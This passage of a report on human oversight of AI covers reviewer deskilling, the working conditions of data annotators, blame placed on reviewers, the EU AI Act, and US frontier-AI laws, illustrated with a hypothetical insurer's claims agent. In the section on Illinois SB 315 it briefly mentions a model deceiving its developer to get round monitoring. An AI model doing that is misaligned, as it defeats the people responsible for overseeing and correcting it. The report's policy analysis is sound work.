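### Whether experts lose their skill

People who already know how to judge work may get worse at it if they rely on AI. The best-known study of this is by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), which Sánchez describes in detail. It covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish colonoscopy centres that introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths on the screen. In procedures done without AI, the doctors found an adenoma 28.4% of the time in the three months before the system was introduced and 22.4% of the time in the three months after.

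That drop would be worrying over so short a time, but lost skill may not explain all of it. Margondai and colleagues summarise the published criticisms. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas found per procedure did not fall significantly.

Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The less experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of procedures before, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% after its removal. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the change from before to after was close to zero. The experienced doctors found such polyps in 28.3% of procedures before and 27.2% after. The experienced doctors' results are compatible with anything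 from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise, whereas the Polish study estimated a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma.

Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures at the time, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. However, the less experienced Norwegians had about 17 months more practice by the final phase, which could have hidden some loss. Three of them also did 25 or fewer procedures in that phase.

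Other colonoscopy studies are more encouraging. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than those who had trained without it, although they compared only six doctors.

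Finding a growth on a screen is quite different from judging a claim. Aviation may be a closer comparison, because research on pilots distinguishes physical from mental skills. Margondai and colleagues report that automation leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakens their ability to keep track of a situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Supervisors of AI systems need these same abilities.

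Earlier technologies didn't always have this effect. Calculators improved students' mathematical skills in reviews covering dozens of classroom studies. Margondai and colleagues note that a person using a calculator still has to set up the problem, while a generative AI system can do that too. They hypothesize that the two may therefore affect skills differently. The insurer could test this on its own staff by having each handler decide some claims without the agent every month and comparing the results over time.

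### Ways to train people

Catalini and colleagues emphasise simulated practice more than any other remedy. The insurer has thousands of closed claims, and experts have already established the right answers to some of them for its tests. A trainee could decide each claim, write down her reason and then see the expert's. At 20 minutes a claim, 1,000 claims would take her about eight weeks. She would find out about each mistake at once, whereas on a real claim she might never find out.

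Catalini and colleagues expect AI simulations to be far more efficient than traditional education, but their argument is theoretical and not based on a trial. Trainees who practise on closed files also see all the information the original handler asked for, so they won't learn to notice when they need to ask for more, for example by phoning a plumber. Someone also has to pay for this practice, which produces nothing a customer wants.

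Protected junior work partly avoids that last problem. The insurer could reserve 1% of claims, or 100 a day, for beginners to decide without the agent. If each claim takes a beginner 30 minutes and a senior handler ten minutes to check, the scheme requires about 67 hours of work a day. That is half as much as the whole selective review plan, which is a lot for 1% of the claims, but the company also gets 100 human decisions a day to compare with the agent's.

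A competitor can hire trainees once they are skilled, without having paid to train them, so each insurer has a reason to train too few people. An industry-wide levy or shared training scheme might work better than leaving training to each insurer. Whoever pays, the beginners have to decide claims themselves. If they spend their training approving the agent's drafts, they will get little of the practice that Gan's argument depends on.

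Rotating between producing work and checking it would suit people who are already skilled. Bainbridge recommended something similar for plant operators, and a senior handler could easily decide claims unaided one day a week. But the Polish doctors in the colonoscopy study were already working both with and without AI, and their unaided detection still fell. If they really lost skill, occasional unaided work isn't enough, and handlers may also need feedback on their decisions.

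Certificates can help employers judge applicants. ISACA, an association for IT auditors, offers one in AI audit, and the International Association of Privacy Professionals offers one in AI governance. Training for these certificates can teach auditors which records to request and which risks to ask about, but it can't replace experience of the work they are auditing. Completing a course may not mean that someone can catch errors, since the doctors who had 20 hours of training were still misled.

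A practical exam would be better evidence. Applicants could decide some claims without AI and then review a set of drafts with planted errors. Reviewing 50 faulty drafts and 50 sound ones would take five hours at three minutes each. The result would give an applicant's catch rate only to within about 13 percentage points, which is precise enough to identify a very poor reviewer but not to rank the good ones. Nearly everyone would also be more alert during the exam than on an ordinary day, when 98% of drafts are fine.

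## Employers, pay and working conditions

The insurer needs 23 reviewers on duty for its selective plan. It could employ them directly, pay an outsourcing firm to run a review centre, or hire experienced claims handlers through an online platform. The choice affects what the reviewers earn, how fast they have to work and who loses money when few claims come in.

| | Salaried staff | Outsourced centre | Expert platform |
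|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the worker has a contract with | The developer or deployer | The outsourcing firm | The platform, usually as an independent contractor |
| Basis of pay | Salary | Wage | Hours logged or tasks accepted |
| When work runs out | The employer keeps paying | The firm keeps paying until it makes people redundant | The worker earns nothing |
| What the worker knows about the system | Usually a good deal | Depends on the client | Often not even the client's name |

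Developers tend to keep alignment researchers and senior testers on salary, since they need access to unreleased models and may spend months on one problem. Deployers often add checking to existing jobs instead of hiring, and employees may get no extra pay for it. The Jamaica Gleaner's *AI is creating jobs as well as erasing them* (2026) repeats a retail director's complaint about spending extra time checking AI-supplied information, then more time setting up meetings with other supervisors about it.

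SOMO, a Dutch non-profit that researches multinational companies, explains that many platforms pay by the task, and only if the client approves the result. The client who judges the work therefore saves money by rejecting it. Platforms for professionals more often pay by the hour, which removes that problem but gives the platforms a reason to track workers' time closely.

### How a task reaches a worker

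For a feature in *New York* magazine and The Verge, Dzieza (2026) interviewed more than 30 people who produce and grade training data. A typical project starts when an AI laboratory finds that its model is weak at, for example, chemistry, and pays a contractor such as Mercor or Scale AI to find chemists. The chemists work until they have produced enough data for a batch, and then the project stops while the laboratory checks whether the data improved the model. The laboratory may then want more data, want something slightly different, or go to another contractor.

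The contractor splits the work into small parts. One person writes a request and a detailed checklist, called a rubric, for judging the answer. Other people grade the rubric, use it to grade the model's answers, or write an ideal answer. Some projects accept only requests that make the model fail. In *I Work in Hollywood*, a screenwriter describes using a long set of rules to grade a chatbot's replies to questions such as "Am I lovable?" from 1 to 5, and having to justify each grade.

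The laboratory decides what work it wants and what standard it will accept. The contractor turns this into an hourly rate and a target time, which the worker can accept or refuse. Suppose a laboratory pays $100 for each finished task, and the contractor expects a task to take an hour at $60. If new instructions make each task take 90 minutes, the contractor's labour cost rises to $90 and its margin falls from $40 to $10. It can restore the margin by cutting pay to $40 an hour or by requiring workers to still finish in an hour. Nearly every Mercor worker Dzieza interviewed said that demands grew while pay and time allowances shrank.

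In November 2025 Mercor ended a project in which about 5,000 people tagged the contents of Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour. It then invited them to a project that turned out to be the same job at $16 an hour. The new rate was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. A supervisor wrote that Mercor would not actively hire in those states but would let people already on the project continue.

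Mercor also had workers install software that recorded their activity to the second, and the company could deduct time the software classed as unproductive. Some people switched the software off and worked unpaid to appear to meet their targets. A retail expert whose time limit fell from eight hours a task to three and a half secretly asked chatbots for help. Contractors forbid this because laboratories are paying for human judgment, and in her case the shorter time limit gave the laboratory worse data that looked the same.

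The insurer could make the same mistake with its reviewers. If it paid $3 a draft, a reviewer who cut the time per draft from three minutes to 90 seconds would raise their pay from $60 to $120 an hour. In Lijo's model, someone who catches 70% of faults in three minutes catches only 45% in half the time. Paying by the hour removes the incentive to rush, but only if the target time is long enough to read the file.

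Confidentiality rules also keep pay down. Workers usually don't know the client's name and aren't allowed to describe their projects in detail. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that workers can't demand what they are worth if they can't prove what they have done.

### Advertised rates and actual earnings

Recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights lawyers in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) gives rates of $150 an hour or more for specialists, including programmers, legal experts and investment bankers. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, a summary of a Bloomberg report from November 2025, describes doctors, engineers and other professionals earning hundreds of dollars an hour. But Mercor's advertised rates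 for jobs such as medical secretary and private detective ranged from $20 to $185.

Laboratory staff earn salaries, and most of the public figures come from job advertisements. In December 2025 OpenAI offered $555,000 a year plus shares for a head of preparedness, who oversees its work on dangerous abilities. This is a senior post, so its pay is a poor guide to what ordinary researchers earn. Most offers in AISI's 2025 advertisements were between £65,000 and £145,000. A lawyer working through a platform at $400 an hour would earn over $800,000 a year if she worked 40 hours a week, but no platform guarantees that many hours.

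General annotators earn far less than specialists. A researcher at ADM+S, an Australian research centre, interviewed data workers and found that people with PhD-level qualifications in rich countries could earn A$400 to A$800 an hour, but such tasks were rare. Most interviewees did general work, such as drawing boxes around objects in images, which normally paid as little as A$6 a day or even less.

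Raymond (2026) surveyed data workers in Egypt, who earned an average of $58.76 a month from platforms, while the country's monthly minimum wage is about $147. Platform work isn't always full-time, so the comparison doesn't show that their hourly pay is below the minimum. Still, three out of four needed the platform income to pay their bills.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report from the Communications Workers of America, a trade union, presents a survey of 160 data workers in the United States. Their median wage was $15 an hour and their median week had 29 paid hours. A worker at both medians would earn $435 a week, or about $22,600 over a full year. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for this time. Someone with 29 hours paid at $15 and eight unpaid hours of waiting earns about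 $11.80 an hour overall.

AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites an older survey, from 2022, that found even more unpaid time. Workers in poorer countries spent 22.7 hours a week on a platform and were paid for 14.8 of them. Counting the unpaid hours lowers any advertised hourly rate by about a third.

Unpaid waiting time also weakens minimum rates. Anthropic told the news agency AFP (2025) that it requires its contractors to pay data labellers at least $16 an hour and to follow rules on the wellbeing of people who handle sensitive content. The rate is a real protection for someone in Nairobi, but it would be below the legal minimum in California. If the rule doesn't cover waiting, someone paid $16 an hour for 29 hours who also waits eight hours unpaid would earn about $12.50 an hour overall.

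Mercor's own totals allow a rough estimate of what specialists earn. The company was paying out over $1.5 million a day in late 2025, and by March 2026 it said about 30,000 professionals worked on its platform each week. That averages around $350 a week per person, which is less than one hour's pay at the rate in the lawyers' advertisement. The two totals are from different months, and many people want only a few hours of work, so $350 isn't what a full-time worker would make. One playwright told Dzieza of earning $10,000 a month.

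Whether irregular hours are a hardship depends on who is doing the work. An Oxford Economics (2025) survey, hosted on Scale AI's site, found that 84% of US annotators had at least a bachelor's degree and 94% had other professional or academic activities. But in the union's survey, 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities and a quarter relied on public assistance. Nobody has a complete list of data workers from which to draw a random sample, and each survey comes from a body with an interest in the answer. The work probably suits a university lecturer who wants extra income much better than a laid-off screenwriter with rent to pay.

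### Distressing content and the end of Sama

Some annotators read or watch disturbing material. To train a model to recognise descriptions of child abuse, for example, a developer needs people to read and label examples. Stanford Social Innovation Review reports that Sama, an outsourcing firm with a large office in Nairobi, paid Kenyan workers as little as $1.32 an hour after tax to review tens of thousands of toxic passages for OpenAI. Sama also moderated content for Facebook. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), from the German development agency GIZ, lists mental trauma, low wages and unpaid wages among the hazards of this work.

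A lawsuit in 2024 alleged severe post-traumatic stress, depression and anxiety among 140 of Sama's former moderators, according to Shopifreaks' *Sama, a Nairobi-based AI outsourcing firm* (2026). In early 2026, workers reported having to view private footage from Meta's smart glasses, including people in bathrooms. Meta ended the contract and said Sama did not meet its standards. In April, Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi, as Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports.

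In November Sama wrote to its creditors that it was winding down and selling its assets. The letter, which Perrigo (2026) saw and reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, blamed litigation. Losing Meta's business must have hurt as well, since Sama laid off over a thousand people after Meta left.

Both the contract and its end harmed the workers. When a laboratory drops a contractor over poor conditions, the people who suffered those conditions lose their jobs, while the laboratory can buy the same work elsewhere. It would help the workers more if the laboratory paid for counselling and shorter shifts and checked that the contractor provided them. Former moderators were still pressing their case that month, and Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, asks who is accountable for the harm they describe. Because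 Sama is in liquidation, they have more reason to seek redress from Meta.

### From general annotators to specialists

Early chatbots learned from sample answers and ratings provided by large numbers of people, which Dzieza explains produced models that sounded clever but were often unreliable. Programming was an exception because software could test whether code worked. Law and finance had no such test, so laboratories began paying professionals to write detailed criteria for good work. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) reports that Mercor places tens of thousands of experts, including doctors, lawyers and social workers, in part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

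A contractor in this market can employ only a small fraction of its workforce directly. Surge AI had about 110 employees in 2025 and had contracted with over a million labellers. Its 2024 revenue was $1.2 billion.

Contractors can lose clients for reasons unrelated to their workers, and labellers can then lose projects however well they do the work. In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI and hired its chief executive. Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) reports that Google also planned to leave Scale, and describes concerns that Meta might learn about its rivals' development work through the company.

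People still do general annotation, including the 5,000 who tag Instagram videos. Specialist work is also insecure. A linguist who had written rubrics steadily for a year found late in 2025 that he could rarely think of a question the model failed. His output fell from three or four rubrics a week to one, and the project ended. He had been out of work for five months when Dzieza spoke to him. Ruth Fowler, a screenwriter, wrote in Longreads that she was hired and fired on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026.

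Mercor responds that this is project work, which can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change, and that many complaints come from people who expected a full-time job. It told Longreads that it tries to give as much notice as possible. This defense is partly fair, because the laboratories often don't know what data they will want next month. But Mercor could carry some of that risk itself, for instance by paying people for a week after a project stops. Any contractor that did this would have higher costs than its rivals, and they all compete for a handful of very large clients.

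Plaintiffs in several lawsuits, including three class actions filed against Mercor in about six months, argue that platforms control workers so closely that they should count as employees, with rights such as overtime pay. At Covalen in Dublin, whose staff train AI for Meta, workers went on strike in January 2026 for union recognition and better pay, SOMO reports. Platform workers would find it harder to organise. Glenn Danas, a lawyer in the suits against Mercor, points out that Uber drivers have to be in a particular city, while a data company can recruit wherever people will accept lower pay.

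### Why some supervisory jobs are better than others

*Humans in the Loop* (2026), an MIT study of more than twenty companies, found that generative AI was moving professional and technical workers from doing tasks to supervising them. Older jobs supervising machines vary widely in pay and appeal. People generally consider operating a nuclear power station interesting and well paid, if intense. Overseeing automated machines in factories often pays less, and employers find those jobs harder to fill.

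The study draws the same distinction among new jobs. Some people review what an AI system has written, which can be tedious, while others interpret information and troubleshoot, which takes more skill and holds their attention better. Both kinds of worker are "in the loop" at the insurer. A reviewer who approves 120 windscreen letters a day has the tedious job, and a specialist who works out why a surveyor's report and the agent's draft disagree about a cracked wall has the interesting one.

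Pay probably also depends on how expensive a worker's mistakes could be and how hard she is to replace. A reactor operator needs long training, and a mistake could be extremely expensive, so the employer has good reason to pay for competence and to listen when she objects. A factory can replace a machine operator more easily. Well-paid work can also be dull, as it is for a lawyer who earns $400 an hour ticking boxes on a rubric.

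The companies in the study used AI for different problems, which seems likely to affect the jobs left for people. Some wanted to clear bottlenecks of simple, near-routine tasks, which could easily leave a person reviewing a queue of near-identical drafts. Others used AI to predict what experts in different departments would say about a document, or to help beginners work in an unfamiliar field. Supervising these uses takes more judgment, which a beginner may not yet have.

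The researchers also found that companies varied a lot in how they used the technology, and they conclude that management practices matter. The study covers early experiments and doesn't measure how much a particular change improves a job. But if similar tools produce good jobs at one company and bad ones at another, a company can't blame the tool for the bad ones.

### Blame without power

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb blame, protecting the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

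One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand and lost control. They made serious mistakes, but automation had also left them with little practice at manual flying, much as Bainbridge had warned. Blaming only the pilots overlooks this lack of practice, which designers and airlines could change.

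The writer Cory Doctorow makes a harsher version of the argument in his column *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI* (2025). He calls a person who is assisted by a machine a "centaur", and a person who assists a machine and has to keep up with it a "reverse centaur". One example of a reverse centaur is a delivery driver whose van is full of cameras that monitor his eyes. Doctorow also imagines a hospital that dismisses most of its radiologists and has the rest check an AI system's diagnoses at great speed. The hospital saves money, and if the system misses a tumour, the hospital can blame the radiologist who signed off on the diagnosis.

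The insurer's figures show how this could happen without anyone intending it. Its 84 reviewers check every draft between them, but 60 faulty decisions still go out each day. Over 220 working days, the average reviewer approves about 160 of these. If the insurer disciplined people for each one that came to light, it could discipline any reviewer it chose.

Suppose it then halves the team to 42 and allows 90 seconds a draft. If the catch rate falls to 45%, as in Lijo's model, about 110 faulty decisions go out each day. Each reviewer then approves about 575 faulty decisions a year, more than three times as many as before, because of a staffing decision she had no part in.

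Employers can reasonably reply that somebody has to answer for a decision, and that a person who has read the file is better placed to do so than a distant manager. Reviewers can also be careless, and a company that never held them responsible would encourage them to approve everything unread. Companies defend monitoring as a way to record hours accurately and stop people from secretly using AI. Doctorow's hospital example is hypothetical, and a radiologist with plenty of time and a good second reader may well prefer her new job.

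An employer can fairly blame a reviewer for an error only if she could have prevented it. If it gives her 90 seconds to review a 40-page file, it can blame her for not using the time, but not for failing to read the whole file.

### Designing a better job

Giving reviewers more time is the easiest fix, though it costs money. The insurer should base its target on how long reviewers need to reach an acceptable catch rate on planted faults, not on how many drafts it wants to clear. It should also take responsibility for the expected misses. A reviewer who catches 70% of planted faults, about the same as her colleagues, has done her job, even if newspapers later report on one of her approvals.

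Reviewers with the authority to reject drafts also need the time to do it. A reviewer on the full plan rejects between seven and eight drafts a day. If each rejection takes an extra five minutes to explain, she spends nearly 40 minutes a day on explanations, or a tenth of her reviewing time. With a fixed quota of 120 drafts, she can make up that time only by reading the others faster or rejecting fewer. The insurer should subtract rejections from the quota and require managers to record their reasons for overruling any rejection.

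Serious harm can result when the people overseeing an AI system have little authority to challenge it. The Jamaica Gleaner describes how the Dutch tax authorities used algorithms to flag families for fraud investigations, in which tens of thousands of parents faced false accusations. The newspaper puts much of the blame on the lack of human supervisors who could question the algorithms' results.

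Varied work raises staffing costs, but the claims reviewers decide themselves offset part of the expense. If each reviewer on the selective plan spent one day in five deciding claims without the agent, the insurer would need 29 people on duty instead of 23. The added staff time would cover about 108 claims a day at 20 minutes each, keep reviewers' skills in use and give the insurer human decisions to compare with the agent's. Reviewers could also spend some afternoons with the debuggers, tracing the faults they had reported. *Humans in the Loop* similarly recommends designing jobs for learning and mobility, with interfaces that let people see what the system is doing.

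Platform workers would gain more from pay for waiting time than from variety. For someone in the union's survey with 29 paid hours and eight unpaid ones, it would add $120 a week, or about 28%. The laboratory would probably cover most of that cost, which would give it a reason to plan its projects so that fewer people waited. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who studies automation, suggested to Dzieza that data workers may need organisations like unions to stop companies from playing them off against one another. Without such organisations, a contractor that pays for waiting can lose its next project to one that doesn't.

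## Law, audit and professional standards

A reviewer at the insurer needs time to read the claim file, enough knowledge to judge it and the power to reject the AI agent's draft. If her employer withholds any of these, she can usually only complain or leave. Some laws will require employers to provide all three. Others require the companies that build the most powerful models to have plans for managing the models' dangers, and one of these laws also requires an outside audit.

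### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act's oversight duties cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness, or control safety functions in medical devices. Article 14 governs how a provider (roughly, a developer) designs such a system, and Article 26 governs how a deployer uses it.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five things the provider must enable overseers to do. The table's examples apply them to the insurer's agent.

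| What the overseer must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies | She knows that the agent sometimes applies the wrong year's policy wording |
| Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that a fluent refusal letter may make her less likely to open the policy |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether "90% confident" means that nine in ten such drafts are right |
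| Disregard, override or reverse the output | She can reject a refusal, and the letter doesn't go out |
| Intervene or stop the system safely | She can halt the agent without leaving payments half made |

A provider could meet the second of these by putting a warning about automation bias on the screen, since everyone who read it would be aware of the problem. But the AI course in the trial that Sánchez described didn't stop bad suggestions from harming doctors' reasoning. Article 14 also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and an authority could use that word to demand more than a warning. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance testing can't easily establish whether oversight is effective. An inspector can check that a stop button works, but it is much harder to test whether a reviewer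 would press it in time.

Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months, and tell employees before using such a system in their workplace.

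The Act leaves deployers free to organise their own staff, so it sets no minimum number of reviewers or minutes per case. A company could give a well-trained reviewer 90 seconds for a 40-page file and argue that it had complied. Its compliance would depend largely on whether "necessary support" includes time, which the article doesn't specify.

Both articles place their duties on companies and public bodies, and neither penalizes a reviewer for missing an error. This is sensible because the employer controls most of what determines how many errors she catches.

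Article 14 is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as using a camera to identify a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If this rule would be disproportionate, EU or national law can waive it for police, border and asylum authorities, whose mistakes could deprive someone of their liberty. As with any second review, two people looking at the same blurred photograph may also make the same mistake.

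### When the duties apply

Articles 14 and 26 don't apply yet. They were due to cover most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect six days before that date and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both dates.

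According to the regulation, the rules were delayed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. Without the delay, companies would have had to follow the rules before anyone had settled how to show compliance. The drawback is that employers need not meet the new duties for at least another 16 months.

A system already in use on the starting date comes under these rules of the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could therefore introduce a recruitment system in November 2027 and avoid the oversight duties for years by making no significant changes to its design. This would give it a reason not to make improvements its own reviewers had asked for.

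The same regulation weakened a training duty that was already in force. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Now they have to take measures to support it but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level, so an hour's online course might be enough.

Articles 14 and 26 probably wouldn't apply to the insurer's agent even after 2027. Annex III lists risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but not claims for storm damage or burst pipes. Wrongly refusing a house-fire claim can do more harm than overcharging for life insurance, so the list is an imperfect guide to which decisions need oversight.

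An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), may do more for the insurer's customers. Since 2018 it has restricted decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Where the GDPR allows such a decision, the person affected can usually demand that a human reconsider it. Under EU regulators' guidance, companies can't avoid the restriction by adding a token reviewer, because the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

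In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on credit scores produced by SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it. By similar reasoning, if an insurer's reviewers accepted almost every refusal an AI agent drafted, a customer whose claim was refused could argue that the agent made the decision.

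### State laws in the United States

California, New York and Illinois regulate the development of the most powerful models. Their laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. An ordinary insurer that rents a model has no duties under these laws.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
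|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes California's SB 53 as the first law of its kind in the country. Developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report on new models, share their risk assessments with the state and protect whistleblowers. They therefore need people to test models for dangerous abilities, write up the results and track incidents. The California State Assembly's analysis called the bill's approach "very light-touch". An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits, but the governor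 vetoed it in 2024.

New York's law requires similar work and gives the state more means to supervise it. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a new office in the Department of Financial Services can make detailed rules. Large developers must file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the office's costs (Cybersecurity Law Report, *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*). These payments let the office hire specialists without relying entirely on the state budget.

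The 72-hour reporting limit in New York and Illinois also affects staffing, because staff who recognise an incident on Friday evening must report it by Monday evening. Under Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a critical incident can include a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring, outside a test and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer can report this only if someone is watching the model's internal use and can tell deception from an ordinary malfunction.

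The Illinois law also directly protects some oversight workers. Developers may not punish employees for reporting a serious danger to the authorities if their job is to assess or manage such risks. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it a monthly update. The protection covers employees, so it may not extend to a freelance annotator who finds such a danger while working through a platform.

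From 2028, large AI developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor examines whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements for its safety framework and describes any material departures. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for safety have real power. The lead auditor signs the report, which must list everyone who worked on it and explain their methods. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

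These audits are limited because the law lists subjects that a framework must cover, such as how the developer defines dangerous abilities, but doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. A developer with a weak framework could follow it fully and receive a good report. The audit could still expose vague promises. For instance, an auditor could press a developer to state what test result would change its conclusion, a statement Mowshowitz found missing at Anthropic.

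The law will create skilled jobs, but probably not many. If ten developers qualified and each audit took 20 people three months, the work would equal 50 full-time jobs. The hypothetical insurer alone would need 84 reviewers on duty each day to read all its agent's drafts.

### Whether required oversight works

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions. Others emphasise that officials may depart from an algorithm's advice, or require their involvement to be "meaningful". Green argued that the evidence suggests people often can't do what the policies expect, such as noticing an algorithm's mistakes and correcting its biases. He also argued that the policies can legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can defend a doubtful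 algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision.

The second fault is more serious than the first because it can lead a government to adopt a system it would otherwise have rejected. A check that simply failed would leave the public no worse off than having no check, apart from the cost. Suppose officials won't accept an algorithm that wrongly stops benefits for 2% of families, but agree to it once a caseworker has to approve each decision. If the caseworker catches a tenth of the errors, 1.8% of families wrongly lose benefits they would have kept without the approval requirement.

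Green's argument doesn't show that oversight always fails. Human review of speech-recognition notes, for instance, removed most of the clinically significant errors. Green studied policies for government algorithms, and much of the evidence about people's performance came from older tools that gave a score or recommendation. A reviewer who can compare a claim letter with the policy has a much better chance of catching an error than a judge who receives a risk score with no reasons. Each oversight requirement should therefore be tested before anyone relies on it.

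Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that people can oversee it as planned. Gaube and colleagues similarly judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. Their most demanding standard, "synergy", is that people and the AI system together should do better than either would alone. In the experiments that Margondai and colleagues discuss, combinations of people and AI did not meet this standard on average.

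The insurer could produce this kind of evidence with fairly little work. Suppose a regulator required it to show that its reviewers catch more than 60% of faulty drafts. If they actually catch 70%, a test with about 140 planted faults would give the insurer an 80% chance of passing, with a 5% risk of passing a team that catches exactly 60%. Reading 140 drafts takes seven hours at three minutes each. The insurer would need separate tests for refusals and payments, and new ones whenever the agent changed substantially.

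Other decisions are much harder to test. A control-room operator may need to stop a system only once in five years, so the employer has to rely on drills. When a parole board keeps a prisoner in jail, nobody can know whether that prisoner would have reoffended if released. If a company can't measure whether its overseers improve decisions, requiring evidence that they do would in effect forbid it to rely on them. Green would accept that consequence for government. This seems reasonable when the algorithm's value is also doubtful, but it could be a mistake if the algorithm clearly makes fewer errors than the officials it replaces.

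Green also wants to move responsibility from individual overseers to institutions. He proposes that the public or its representatives review an agency's case for an algorithm before the agency adopts it. This would make senior officials answer for a choice that caseworkers can't control. But an institution can produce the required paperwork without checking the algorithm carefully, so someone outside it needs the skill and access to challenge its evidence. The proposal also fits a government agency better than a private insurer, whose software the public doesn't normally review. For a private company, a regulator or auditor would have to do the review.

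### What an inspector would examine

The time reviewers spend on each case can show that their oversight is only nominal. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported for ProPublica in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, after a computer system flagged mismatches between diagnoses and treatments. Cigna disputed the account and described the system as a simple way to speed up payment for common, low-cost procedures. Many of the rejections may have been correct, but nobody could have read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds.

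An inspector would need several kinds of evidence, because each has an innocent explanation or an easy way to fake it.

| Evidence | What could be wrong | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection rate | Reviewers approve everything | A very accurate system needs few rejections |
| Time per case | Nobody could have read the file | A reviewer can leave a file open without reading it |
| Catch rate on planted faults | Reviewers miss serious errors | The company may plant only easy faults |
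| Rejections that managers overrule | Reviewers have no real authority | Some rejections are mistakes |
| Training records | Staff don't know how the system fails | Attending a course doesn't prove competence |
| Power to stop the system | The button doesn't work, or staff fear using it | A system that never needed stopping leaves no record |
| Repairs after repeated rejections | Nobody acts on what reviewers find | Some faults take months to fix |

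On full review, the insurer's reviewers reject 630 drafts a day, 140 of them faulty. If they rejected 630 drafts at random, they would stop only about 13 faulty ones, but an inspector who looked only at the rejection rate would see no difference.

Published targets also change behaviour. If inspectors expected three minutes per draft, software could keep each file open for three minutes. Several figures that have to agree with one another are harder to fake. For example, 42 reviewers who each work six hours a day and handle 10,000 drafts a day between them have only about 90 seconds per draft, whatever their time records show.

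The law firm DLA Piper advises companies to record and analyse cases where people override an AI system, and to use patterns of disagreement to improve its monitoring, training and rules. An inspector could choose ten rejections with the same cause and ask what happened next. If the insurer had corrected ten letters but never told a debugger about the old policy wording, the company would be failing at its job even though its reviewers were doing theirs.

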